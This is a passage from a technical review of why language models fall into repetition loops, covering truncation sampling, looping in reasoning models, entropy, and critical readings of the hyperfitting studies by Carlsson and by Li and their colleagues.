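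Training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) compared small models trained on the same collection of text, The Pile. Each model started with two random tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token, based only on the last two. Pythia-160M ended up repeating one token forever for 43% of the starting pairs, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M and none for models of similar size from two other families. These results suggest that models trained on the same data can differ in their tendency to repeat. However, normal generation uses far more than two tokens of context, and the study did not manipulate the training data, so it can't refute the experiments that did.

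These explanations are compatible. Training on repetitive text can lead a model to learn copying, attention heads can carry out the copying, and during generation each repetition then makes another more likely. The evidence is stronger for how loops persist than for why they begin.

### Truncation sampling

Sampling can break a loop, but Holtzman and colleagues found that unrestricted sampling from GPT-2 often produced incoherent text. They attributed this to errors in the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a very low probability but together come up often. If unsuitable tokens have a total probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token text has only a 13% chance of avoiding them all. Tail errors don't explain the loops in greedy decoding, because greedy decoding never picks a token from the tail.

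Truncation sampling removes the tail before drawing a token. The methods differ in where they cut:

- Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, cuts where the total probability reaches p.
- Min-p sampling keeps tokens with at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.09 when the top token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when it has 0.1.
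- Eta sampling uses entropy to set the cutoff. It keeps tokens with a probability above the smaller of ε and α·exp(−H), where ε and α are constants and H is the entropy of the distribution. The cutoff falls when many continuations are plausible.

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical reason for excluding low-probability tokens when sampling. A language model computes its logits from an internal vector with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can't represent every possible distribution and may have to give some probability to tokens that should have none. They proved that a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero. The threshold also removes some valid tokens.

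The benefits of min-p are disputed. Its developers presented it as a way to get creative but coherent text at high temperatures, citing human ratings as part of the evidence. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reanalyzed those ratings and found that the original paper had left out the scores for basic sampling, a third of the scores collected. The developers later added the missing scores to a table but did not revise their conclusions to match. The omission weakens the human evidence that min-p is better than other methods, though it doesn't show that min-p is worse.

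Truncation can also make a loop impossible to leave. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least p, nucleus sampling removes every alternative. Chen and Wang tested 150 repeated passages on each of their eleven models. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages left the model no token that would exit the loop during the last ten repetitions. The range was 85% to 100% with min-p at 0.1, and the figure was zero with unrestricted sampling.

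A loop can last a very long time even when it is possible to leave it. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B 360 times for structured output such as tables and lists. At a temperature of 0.6 without truncation, 53 responses looped until they reached the length limit. Under the developer's recommended settings, which use truncation, 59 did. Raising the temperature to 1 reduced the number to 24.

Repetition penalties, which lower the logits of tokens that would repeat earlier text, can introduce errors. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". DRY, a method from *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), penalizes only tokens that would extend an exact repeat. Chen and Wang found that it still lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, since derivations often reuse the same expressions.

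### Looping in reasoning models

Loops are still common in open reasoning models at low temperatures. Pipis and colleagues tested nine such models on problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, with 20 responses per problem at each temperature. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on its larger R1 model's output looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on examples written by QwQ-32B, looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B itself looped in only 4%. The instruction-tuned versions of several models looped much less than their reasoning versions. Looping fell as temperature rose, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026)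 notes that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid looping.

The large gap between OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher suggests that small models copy the teacher's probabilities imperfectly. Pipis and colleagues show how this could cause loops. Suppose the teacher takes a useful step with probability 1 − p and goes back to an earlier step with probability p. If the student can't tell the useful step from n − 1 others, cross-entropy training leads it to assign

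(1 − p) / n to each possible step forward, and p to going back

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, going back has a probability of 0.3 and each of the five steps forward has a probability of 0.14, so greedy decoding always goes back, even though the teacher moves forward 70% of the time. A small model trained on a path-finding task of this kind behaved much as predicted. Its greedy accuracy was 5.5%, whereas choosing one of the five paths at random would have given 20%.

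A higher temperature lets the student leave the loop, but the student still hasn't learned the right step. In a version of the task whose training examples sometimes explored wrong paths, the student's responses at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. OpenThinker3's responses to real problems were also longer than its teacher's at high temperatures. The path-finding task is far simpler than mathematics, so it shows that this mechanism can cause loops, but not how many of the loops on real problems it causes.

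In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke loops with 700 problems, such as calculating hundreds of decimal places or solving logic puzzles. Even at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek Qwen model looped on 62% of the problems. Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models all commonly repeated digits. Repeated statements occurred in at most 3% of responses from base and instruction-tuned models, but in 4% to 45% of those from open reasoning models. The most reliable commercial models tested, from 2025, looped on about 5% of the problems.

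Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between looping and model size. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but Duan's sample mixed models with very different training. Among the DeepSeek Qwen models, the looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. Among the Qwen3 reasoning models, it stayed near 30%. Larger models seem to loop less in some families, but training also matters.

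Greedy decoding can also cause repetition that detectors miss when they look for exact repeats. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) found that greedy decoding made a DeepSeek reasoning model use nearly all of its 16,384-token limit on 9.2% of problems, compared with 3.2% for sampling. Most of these responses kept rechecking the same work in different words.

Further training can remove many loops. *Jais 3* (2026) reports tests of six new models on 3,061 prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, 13.8% of responses looped on average, with the highest rates in the smallest models. Loops were most frequent with nearly greedy decoding. An additional training stage aimed at loops reduced the average to 1.2%, so a low temperature doesn't make looping inevitable.

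### Low entropy and repetition are separate

Greedy decoding continues a loop whenever the repeating token is the most probable next token, whether its probability is 0.21 against 0.20 for the runner-up or 0.99 against 0.01. Sampling sometimes picks a less probable token, but neither sampling nor pure sharpening changes the model's ranking of tokens.

A model can also loop when its entropy is high, as Pipis and colleagues showed with a second path-finding task. In the training examples, one of five paths was chosen at random, each with a probability of 0.2, and a wrong choice led back to the start. The trained model's probabilities were close to 0.2, so its entropy was near the maximum of 1.61 nats. But the small differences between them persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same paths and solved only 44% of the problems. At the higher temperatures tested,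 accuracy was about 99%.

The researchers then changed the examples to lower the probability of each path already tried by 0.1. After one wrong choice, the probabilities were 0.1 for that path and 0.225 for each of the other four, with an entropy of 1.57 nats. This tiny reduction in entropy removed the loops. Greedy decoding never repeated a path and solved every problem, because a path already tried no longer ranked first.

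Entropy affects how long a loop lasts under sampling. Suppose a loop is 20 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 on a single alternative. The chance of completing another cycle is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A temperature of 0.5 raises each token's probability to 0.988 and the chance of another cycle to 78%. If the alternative were the more probable token, lowering the temperature would make the loop less likely. A model with very low entropy can therefore write without repeating itself, as some heavily overfitted models do, and it can also give nearly the same well-written answer every time.

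Low entropy inside a loop may also result from the loop. Duan and colleagues found that tokens such as "But" and "Wait", which usually appear where a model is uncertain, became more frequent just before statements began to repeat. Entropy dropped toward zero only when the exact repetition started. Measuring entropy over a whole looping response would therefore make the model look more certain than it was when it got stuck.

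## Can overfitting on a few texts improve generation?

Overfitting a pretrained model on a few thousand short texts can make its greedy output less repetitive and more appealing to readers, even on subjects those texts don't cover. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported this result in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* and named the procedure hyperfitting. Hyperfitting also sharpens the model's predictions and greatly raises its perplexity on new text.

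### The recipe

Carlsson and colleagues fine-tuned four language models (TinyLlama 1.1B, DeepSeek 7B, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1) on 2,000 passages of fiction. Each passage was 256 tokens long, so the training set had about half a million tokens. They trained all the weights of each model with ordinary next-token cross-entropy for 20 epochs, or 5,000 updates with eight passages per batch. They used no weight decay and chose a very small learning rate (0.000001) to preserve what the models had learned in pretraining.

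Training loss fell close to zero, but validation loss never improved. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would therefore have kept the original model. Yet the type-token ratio (TTR) of TinyLlama's greedy continuations rose within a few epochs.

### What readers preferred

The human evaluation used 300 passages, 100 each from Wikipedia, BBC News and a fiction collection. Each model received the first 32 tokens of a passage and wrote the next 224. Freelance judges saw the model's continuation and the original in random order, and chose the one they preferred or called them equally good. Each pair received three judgments, and the score is the share in which the model's text won or tied. A model whose writing was indistinguishable from the originals would score somewhat above 50%, because ties count in its favor.

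| Model | Original, greedy | Original, nucleus sampling | Hyperfitted, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4.9% | 21.1% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.1% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.4% | not tested | 52.4% |

Hyperfitting greatly improved greedy decoding in all four models, probably largely by reducing repetition. Over the last 96 tokens of each text, it raised the TTR of Llama 3.1 8B from 34.5% to 62.6%, compared with 73.8% for the human originals. But varied wording doesn't fully explain readers' scores. The hyperfitted TinyLlama had a higher TTR than Llama 3.1 8B with nucleus sampling (60.0% against 57.0%), yet readers scored it lower.

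The advantage over nucleus sampling is less certain for the stronger models. For Llama 3.1 8B it is 4.4 percentage points, slightly less than two standard errors even if all 900 judgments per model are independent. A breakdown by genre gives the same hyperfitted model an average of 40.7%, which would halve the margin. In a shorter test with 96-token continuations, sampling and hyperfitting were practically tied for DeepSeek (50.0% and 49.4%) and Llama 3.1 8B (50.5% and 50.1%).

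The comparison also used only one sampling setting, with a nucleus of 0.9, at most 50 candidate tokens and a temperature of 0.7. Low temperatures make loops more likely, as Holtzman and colleagues found with GPT-2. A higher temperature might have made sampling perform better against hyperfitting, although it would also have produced more unsuitable tokens.

Carlsson and colleagues write that hyperfitted models can outperform models with ten times as many parameters. This is true when the larger model uses greedy decoding, which is a weak baseline. Even without hyperfitting, Llama 3.1 8B with nucleus sampling scored higher than the 70B model with greedy decoding.

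### Better text with worse perplexity

The researchers also measured the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B on the 300 human-written passages.

| Measure | Original | Hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 13.1 | 103 |
| Cross-entropy (nats) | 2.57 | 4.63 |
| Entropy, as reported | 3.47 | 1.46 |
| Mean probability of the top token | 48.4% | 74.4% |
| Mean probability of the top five tokens together | 73.9% | 92.3% |

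The paper does not give a unit for entropy, but the values are probably in bits. The original model's entropy of 3.47 would then equal 2.41 nats, which is close to its cross-entropy, as one would expect of a base model. If the unit is bits, hyperfitting reduced entropy to about 1.0 nats while raising cross-entropy to 4.63.

These results are compatible with the human ratings because perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, while the judges read text that the model generated. For example, one of the news passages mentions Manchester City. After "Manchester", the original model gave "United" a probability of 42.3% and "City" 21.0%. The hyperfitted model gave them 92.8% and 2.0%, so the loss on "City", the correct token, rose from 1.56 to 3.91 nats. With greedy decoding, both models would have generated "United" here, so a reader would have seen the same word despite the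 higher loss.

The study did not measure calibration, but its figures suggest severe overconfidence. To be calibrated on these passages, the hyperfitted model's top token would have to match the human text 74% of the time. The original model's top token presumably matched it about 48% of the time, and there is little reason to expect hyperfitting to improve that so much. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with TinyLlama and found that the share of wrong top predictions stayed fairly stable while validation perplexity rose sharply. If Llama 3.1 8B behaved the same way, hyperfitting made it overconfident by roughly 25 percentage points.

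### Did the models copy their training texts?

A model that has memorized 2,000 passages of fiction could produce good prose by reciting them. Carlsson and colleagues checked 1,000 further texts from each model for passages shared with the training set, and fewer than 2% of the texts contained a shared run of more than ten tokens. In the main set of texts, however, the longest copied run was 37 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 40 for DeepSeek, compared with 7 and 9 before hyperfitting.

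The researchers then blocked copying during generation. Whenever the last five tokens appeared as a sequence in the training set, the program let the model finish the current word and then set the probability of the next token from the training text to zero. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 42.9% to 41.2% and DeepSeek's from 45.2% to 44.1%, while TinyLlama's rose from 34.3% to 35.0%. These differences are too small to suggest that copying caused the gains.

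The results for separate genres are even better evidence that copying doesn't explain the improvement. When the hyperfitted Llama 3.1 8B continued Wikipedia passages, only 4% of its texts shared more than five consecutive tokens with the fiction training set, the same proportion as before hyperfitting. But its score on these passages rose from 26.0% to 40.4%. On fiction, the proportion with such an overlap rose from 38% to 85%, and the score rose from 21.9% to 41.0%. Exact matching would miss borrowed plots and sentence patterns, but these are very unlikely to explain better encyclopedia articles.

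### Which texts work, and how many

Carlsson and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on news and on Wikipedia with the same recipe. The columns show the genre of the passages the models continued.

| Training texts | Fiction | Wikipedia | News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 26.0% | 24.8% | 24.2% |
| Fiction | 41.0% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 40.7% |
| Wikipedia | 55.5% | 52.6% | 44.5% | 50.9% |
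| News | 59.3% | 77.2% | 62.6% | 66.4% |

Training on news gave the best results in every genre, including fiction. On Wikipedia passages, the judges preferred the human original to the news-trained model's text only 23% of the time. News prose may appeal to people who compare short passages without checking their content. But each row comes from a single training run, so the table can't show how much of the difference is due to the training genre. Carlsson and colleagues draw no conclusion about it.

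The order of the training texts has a surprisingly large effect. The researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B on the same fiction passages with the same random seed, once after shuffling all the passages and once after swapping only two. The most probable next token differed between any two of the resulting models at roughly 30% of positions in the test passages. Many positions fall in the middle of a word, where there is hardly any choice, so the rate at the remaining positions must have been higher.

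Carlsson and colleagues conclude that the training process itself helps determine which token a model ranks first. They do not report how often ordinary fine-tuned models disagree after the same kind of shuffling, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is specific to hyperfitting. It is still hard to reconcile with the models' high confidence, because when two models rank different tokens first, at most one can match the human text, and each model's top choice depended on an arbitrary detail of training.

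Fine-tuning on very few texts may be enough to reduce repetition. The researchers trained TinyLlama on smaller and smaller sets, always for 5,000 updates. Mean type-token ratio (TTR) stayed above 50% with as few as 16 passages, each of which the model saw 2,500 times. With eight passages, TTR was much lower. The batch size was also eight, so every update used the same examples. The judges did not rate the texts generated in this experiment, and a high TTR doesn't guarantee quality. In the main evaluation, the judges agreed in rejecting some texts with a high TTR, though no text with a TTR below about 40% won clear approval from all three.

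### A replication with other models

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four small base models, also on 2,000 samples but for 260 epochs. The table shows results for greedy decoding, averaged over 30 texts per model. Bigram repetition is the share of two-token sequences that repeat earlier ones.

| Model | TTR: original | TTR: hyperfitted | Bigram repetition: original | Bigram repetition: hyperfitted |
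|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Repetition fell sharply in three of the models, but Qwen2.5 still repeated itself almost as often as before. The failure was not inherent to the model, because LoRA reduced its bigram repetition to 0.25, and its TTR rose from 0.37 to 0.78 in a separate test with news articles. How well hyperfitting works evidently depends on the combination of model, training method and data.

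Li and colleagues compared the hyperfitted models with the originals using MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with a maximum of 1. They had no human ratings for this comparison. For Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, greedy decoding from the hyperfitted models scored between 0.82 and 0.91, while min-p sampling from the original models scored between 0.67 and 0.74. In another of their comparisons, however, the hyperfitted Llama 3.2 scored only 0.27 on fiction. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that hyperfitting reduces repetition than that it improves quality.

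### Facts, knowledge and variety

Neither TTR nor reader preference measures accuracy. One prompt in the original study's appendix says that Senator John Breckinridge was seeking a vote on the Twelfth Amendment to the US Constitution. The hyperfitted Llama 3.1 8B continued with a Senate vote of 32 to 22 in 1805. The Senate had only 34 members then, and the states had already ratified the amendment in 1804. The original model gave the right year for ratification but said Breckinridge served in the War of 1812, although he died in 1806. Both continuations are fluent and wrong, so the example shows why reader preference is weak evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that hyperfitting makes errors more common.

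The models kept most of their knowledge. On MMLU, with five example questions in the prompt, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 48.4% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.6% to 60.2%. Results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, were more uneven than Carlsson and colleagues suggest when they report very small effects on most tasks. Without examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences fell from 84.7% to 39.3%. With examples it was about 90% both before and after, so the drop probably came from failing to follow the expected answer format rather than from losing the ability. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, Llama's score fell from 0.54 to 0.30 even with examples.

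Hyperfitting did not make texts for different prompts more alike. The average similarity between each text and its closest match in the set fell for TinyLlama and DeepSeek and hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't rule out mode collapse, because with greedy decoding a model still writes the same story every time it is given the same opening.

Carlsson and colleagues did not sample from the hyperfitted models, but they warn that sampling at a temperature of 1 may be nearly deterministic too. A mean top probability of 74% would leave room for some variation, but that figure was measured on human-written passages, and the models are probably more confident when continuing their own text. Hyperfitting therefore suits uses that need one readable continuation better than uses that need many different ones. In the notes to their code, Carlsson and colleagues advise against adopting the method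 blindly.

### Images, grokking and double descent

The effect also appeared in ImageGPT-Large, a model with 774 million parameters that generates small pictures one visual token at a time. The researchers trained it for 50 epochs on 2,000 photographs, then had it complete new images from their top quarter. With greedy decoding, the original model produced repetitive patterns, while the hyperfitted model's images looked sharper and more like real objects, though this comparison was made only by eye.

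Carlsson and colleagues therefore argue that language models don't repeat themselves simply because natural language is repetitive. The argument is incomplete, because photographs are repetitive too. A patch of sky, for example, may consist of hundreds of almost identical pixels. The experiment shows that the problem also occurs outside text, but it doesn't rule out repetition in the training data as a cause.

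Hyperfitting resembles two other cases in which training past the usual stopping point helps. In grokking, a network fits its training data and then, after much longer training, suddenly begins to succeed on new examples. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows or training continues. Carlsson and colleagues consider hyperfitting a separate phenomenon, mainly for these reasons:

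- TTR improves within a few epochs, as training loss approaches zero, whereas grokking needs a long period at low training loss.
- Researchers have mostly studied the other effects in small networks that start from random weights, not in large pretrained models.
- The other effects concern single predictions, while hyperfitting concerns long texts in which each choice becomes part of the next input.
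- Hyperfitting works without weight decay, which may be an important cause of grokking.

Validation loss never recovers during hyperfitting, but Carlsson and colleagues don't treat this as decisive, because next-token loss is a poor measure of the quality of generated text. They acknowledge that they can't prove the phenomena are fundamentally different without a better validation measure. The closest parallel is probably the over-memorization that Ruan and colleagues found in mathematics, where test perplexity also rose steeply while the answers remained good.

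### Can low loss teach better first choices?

Carlsson and colleagues propose that training to a very low loss teaches a model to rank suitable tokens first, an effect they call top-rank encouragement. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the recorded token, not on how the model ranks the others. If the recorded token has a probability of 0.2, as many as three unsuitable tokens can rank above it. No token can rank above it if its probability is over 0.5, so a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) on a given token guarantees that the token ranks first.

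Near-zero training loss means the token the human writer chose ranks first almost everywhere in the training set. The hypothesis is that the model also gets better at ranking acceptable tokens first in new contexts, even if they are not the tokens a particular writer chose. This would explain why training on fiction improved continuations of news and Wikipedia articles while perplexity on those articles got worse.

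The study offers the idea as speculation and doesn't test it directly. The judges rated whole texts, so their scores don't show whether the top-ranked token was suitable more often at individual positions. In the replication, Llama 3.2's TTR had nearly doubled by epoch 20 and usually peaked between epochs 80 and 140, well before the end of training, so near-zero loss may not be necessary.

A comparison with DeepSeek's own chat model suggests that strong sharpening isn't necessary either.

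| DeepSeek 7B | TTR | Mean probability of the top token | Perplexity on the 32-token openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2% | 49.1% | 34 |
| Chat | 56.2% | 53.0% | 49 |
| Base, hyperfitted | 60.5% | 74.5% | 545 |

The chat model achieved most of the improvement in TTR with only a small increase in confidence. The judges did not rate its texts, and DeepSeek has not disclosed its full training procedure, so the comparison can't identify what reduced the repetition. But it suggests that hyperfitting's very low entropy may be a side effect rather than the cause of the better text. Since sharpening alone would leave greedy output unchanged, hyperfitting must also change which tokens rank first.

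## Does near-zero training loss do more than lower the temperature?

Hyperfitting does more than lower the temperature, because it changes which tokens a model ranks first. Carlsson and colleagues gave the original and hyperfitted versions of TinyLlama the opening of a story in which a man remembers "his wife screaming". With greedy decoding, the original model continued "when he told her he was going to be a dad", then repeated one sentence until the end. The hyperfitted model continued "in joy". Lowering the temperature could not have put "in" ahead of "when", because it keeps tokens in the same order.

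It is harder to establish how many choices change, whether the changes depend on context, and where in the model they arise. Li and colleagues studied these questions in *Beyond Temperature*, mainly with TinyLlama 1.1B.

### The entropy-matched control

Li and colleagues first hypothesized that hyperfitting is equivalent to a low temperature. For each context, they found the temperature at which the original TinyLlama had the same entropy as the hyperfitted one, typically about 0.59. They then compared 30 texts of 256 tokens from each version.

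| Measure | Original, temperature 1 | Original, temperature 0.59 | Hyperfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 2.08 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Type-token ratio (TTR) | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.684 |
| Bigram repetition | 0.592 | 0.604 | 0.140 |
| Trigram repetition | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.069 |
| Same top token as the original | 100% | 99.7% | 57.0% |

They describe it as a paradox that two models with the same entropy wrote very different text, but the control could not have come out any other way, because greedy decoding ignores temperature. The two versions of the original model should write identical texts, and the small differences between them probably come from rounding errors. Raising the hyperfitted model's temperature until its entropy returned to 2.08 nats would likewise leave its greedy text unchanged.

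A more informative control would sample from the original and hyperfitted models at matched entropy, because temperature does affect sampled text. Li and colleagues tested min-p sampling on the original Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Bigram repetition fell to between 0.30 and 0.35, about half its level under greedy decoding, but they do not report matching the entropy of the sampling distributions to that of the hyperfitted models.

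Their results for Qwen2.5 1.5B are better evidence that low entropy doesn't determine how much a model repeats itself. They fine-tuned this model in three ways and got entropies between 1.22 and 1.23 nats, but bigram repetition was 0.65 after training all the weights, 0.25 with LoRA in every layer and 0.21 with LoRA in the last five layers.

A lower temperature for each token can't explain the changed ranking, because it would keep the next tokens in the same order. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts could still explain it, since that can change the order of the next tokens.

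### How much the ranking changes

In the four base models that Li and colleagues hyperfitted, between 55% and 63% of top tokens stayed the same. To find out where the new choices came from, they checked how the original TinyLlama ranked each token that the hyperfitted version wrote. The original ranked 60.9% of them first, 26.2% between 2nd and 10th, and 12.9% below 10th, in some cases below 200th. This analysis covers only 256 tokens, the length of one text in the study, so the 12.9% is 33 tokens and the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 17%.

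Two other studies suggest that this change is unusually large. *The Imitation Game* (2026) trained models to reason with examples based on code. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left 78.9% of top tokens unchanged, and only 5.5% of the trained model's choices came from below the base model's top three. With the reinforcement learning method GRPO, the figures were 95.1% and 0.2%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined only the positions where reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had greatly changed a model's predictions. Even there, more than 80% of the trained model's top tokens had been among the base model's top three. The models and texts differ too much for an exact comparison, but hyperfitting seems to change about twice as many top choices as SFT did and to promote tokens from much lower in the base model's ranking.

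Some of the reordering is arbitrary. When Carlsson and colleagues hyperfitted Llama 3.1 8B on the same texts in different orders, the resulting models disagreed on about 30% of top tokens. If two runs of TinyLlama varied as much, and each changed 43% of the original model's choices, they would make the same change at only 13% to 28% of positions. The figure would be 13% if every disagreement fell where both runs changed the original choice, and 28% if every disagreement fell where only one did. Li and colleagues consider the reordering systematic, but they did not compare repeated runs.

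They also examined the models' choices at each position in human-written texts. The share of tokens promoted from ranks 2 to 10 was 30% to 34%, depending on the model, and most of these were near-synonyms, changes of style or small changes in sentence structure. Another 6% to 13% came from below rank 10, and only a small fraction of those avoided a repetition. (The reported share of unchanged tokens, 43% to 61%, can't be right at its lower end, because the three shares would then add up to at most 90%.)

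This seems to conflict with the explanation that hyperfitted models escape loops by promoting unlikely tokens, but human writing contains few loops to escape. A better test would run both models on the original model's looping text and compare their next-token predictions where each loop begins. Leaving a loop may require very little reordering of tokens. In the path-finding task of Pipis and colleagues, subtracting 0.1 from the probability of each path already tried was enough to stop greedy decoding from repeating it.

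### A fixed preference for certain tokens

Hyperfitting could in principle change the ranking by making the model favor certain words everywhere. To test this, Li and colleagues identified the 500 tokens whose average rank had risen most in the hyperfitted TinyLlama. They measured how much the logits of these tokens had changed on average, and added a fraction of that change to the original model's logits at every step:

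new logits = original logits + α × average change

This bias made repetition worse. Over 20 texts, bigram repetition rose from 0.588 without the bias to 0.609 at α = 0.01 and 0.706 at α = 0.5. TTR fell from 0.449 to 0.409 and 0.215, respectively. The damage at 0.5 is clear, but the difference at 0.01 could easily be chance, since the standard errors are about 0.02.

The test rules out less than Li and colleagues suggest, partly because they never applied the full change (an α of 1). The bias also only raised tokens, although hyperfitting lowers some too. The 500 tokens may also include few of the words that the hyperfitted model writes. In a vocabulary of 32,000, a token that climbs from rank 20,000 to rank 5,000 improves far more than one that climbs from 5 to 1, but it still never appears in greedy text.

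Hyperfitting moves some tokens from below rank 10 to first place, which is a stronger reason to think that the reordering depends on context. If "rain" is 3 logits behind the top token in two places, a fixed bonus of 3.5 logits would put it first in both, whereas a context-dependent change could put it first in only one. Fixed bonuses large enough to lift tokens from below rank 10 to first place would probably make the model repeat them constantly, but hyperfitted models repeat themselves less.

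### The change in the last layer

TinyLlama has 22 layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, and the model calculates its logits from the last layer's vector. Li and colleagues compared each layer's vectors before and after hyperfitting. In the first ten layers, the old and new vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.86, where 1 means the same direction. The distance between them grew slowly to 22.0 at layer 21, then jumped to 81.6 at layer 22.

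The last layer's vectors also varied in more directions. Li and colleagues measured this with the participation ratio:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. With four directions of equal variance, the ratio is 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, it is 1.06. Hyperfitting raised the ratio by 80.8 in TinyLlama's last layer, and it rose in the last layer of the other three base models too.

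Li and colleagues suggest that the extra dimensions help the model separate unlikely tokens that it previously represented in similar ways. Their summary for general readers says that the change of preferred word happens "almost entirely in the network's final stage". The measurements don't establish that. Any training that greatly changes a model's predictions has to change the vectors used to calculate them. The last layer's vectors also include the effects of changes in earlier layers, which later layers can amplify. Part of the jump in distance may come from vectors being longer near the end of the network.

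The size of the expansion also doesn't match the size of the benefit.

| Model | Top tokens unchanged | Rise in last-layer participation ratio | Fall in bigram repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 57.0% | 80.8 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.5% | 28.4 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 36.4 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.9% | 18.3 | 0.46 |

Gemma's last layer expanded the least, but its repetition fell the most. Qwen2.5's last layer expanded more than Gemma's, and Qwen2.5 changed more of its top choices than any other model, but its bigram repetition hardly fell. Neither expanding the last layer nor reordering many tokens is therefore enough to stop a model from repeating itself, because the reordering also has to favor the right tokens.

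Dimensionality can also rise without hyperfitting. Li and colleagues write that it often falls in standard fine-tuning, but Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that it rose during SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO) and fell during RLVR. They used a related measure, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. This doesn't rule out a link between expansion and less repetition, since ordinary fine-tuning can reduce repetition too.

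### Training only the last five layers

Li and colleagues also trained LoRA weights in only the last five layers of each model. This is a more direct test than measuring vectors, because it shows what changing those layers alone can achieve. The table gives bigram repetition.

| Model | Original | All weights trained | LoRA in all layers | LoRA in the last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.592 | 0.140 | 0.331 | 0.345 |
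| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.248 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.657 | 0.235 | 0.209 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.704 | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.242 |

Training the last five layers worked about as well as training LoRA weights in every layer. In TinyLlama, it reduced repetition only 55% as much as training all the weights did, and raised the type-token ratio (TTR) about a quarter as much. For Llama 3.2, a full run on one graphics card took 10.4 hours when training the last five layers and 20.7 hours when training all the weights.

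These results show that changes to the last five layers can greatly reduce repetition. They don't show that the last layers are special, because Li and colleagues did not try LoRA in the first or middle five layers. They also don't show where ordinary hyperfitting has its effect, since training all the weights may reduce repetition through different changes. Copying the hyperfitted model's last layer into the original model would test that more directly.

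For Qwen2.5 1.5B, Li and colleagues also used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to compare the two LoRA versions on 200 pairs of texts. It chose the version with five trained layers in 57.3% of pairs and the other in 41.2%, mainly for coherence. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 50% to 64%, so the advantage may be very small. The comparison did not include the original model, so it can't show whether either version was an improvement.

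### Instruction-tuned models

Li and colleagues applied both kinds of LoRA to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Bigram repetition was between 0.17 and 0.21 afterward, but they don't report it from before hyperfitting, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They also ran no entropy-matched control on these models.

One set of results probably contains a copying error. For Qwen2.5 7B with five trained layers, the entropy (1.219), bigram repetition (0.213) and agreement with the original model's top token (0.459) are identical to those for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and TTR differs by only 0.001. Two models this different in size are very unlikely to match so closely, so the claim that training only the last layers preserves more entropy in the larger Qwen model is unreliable.

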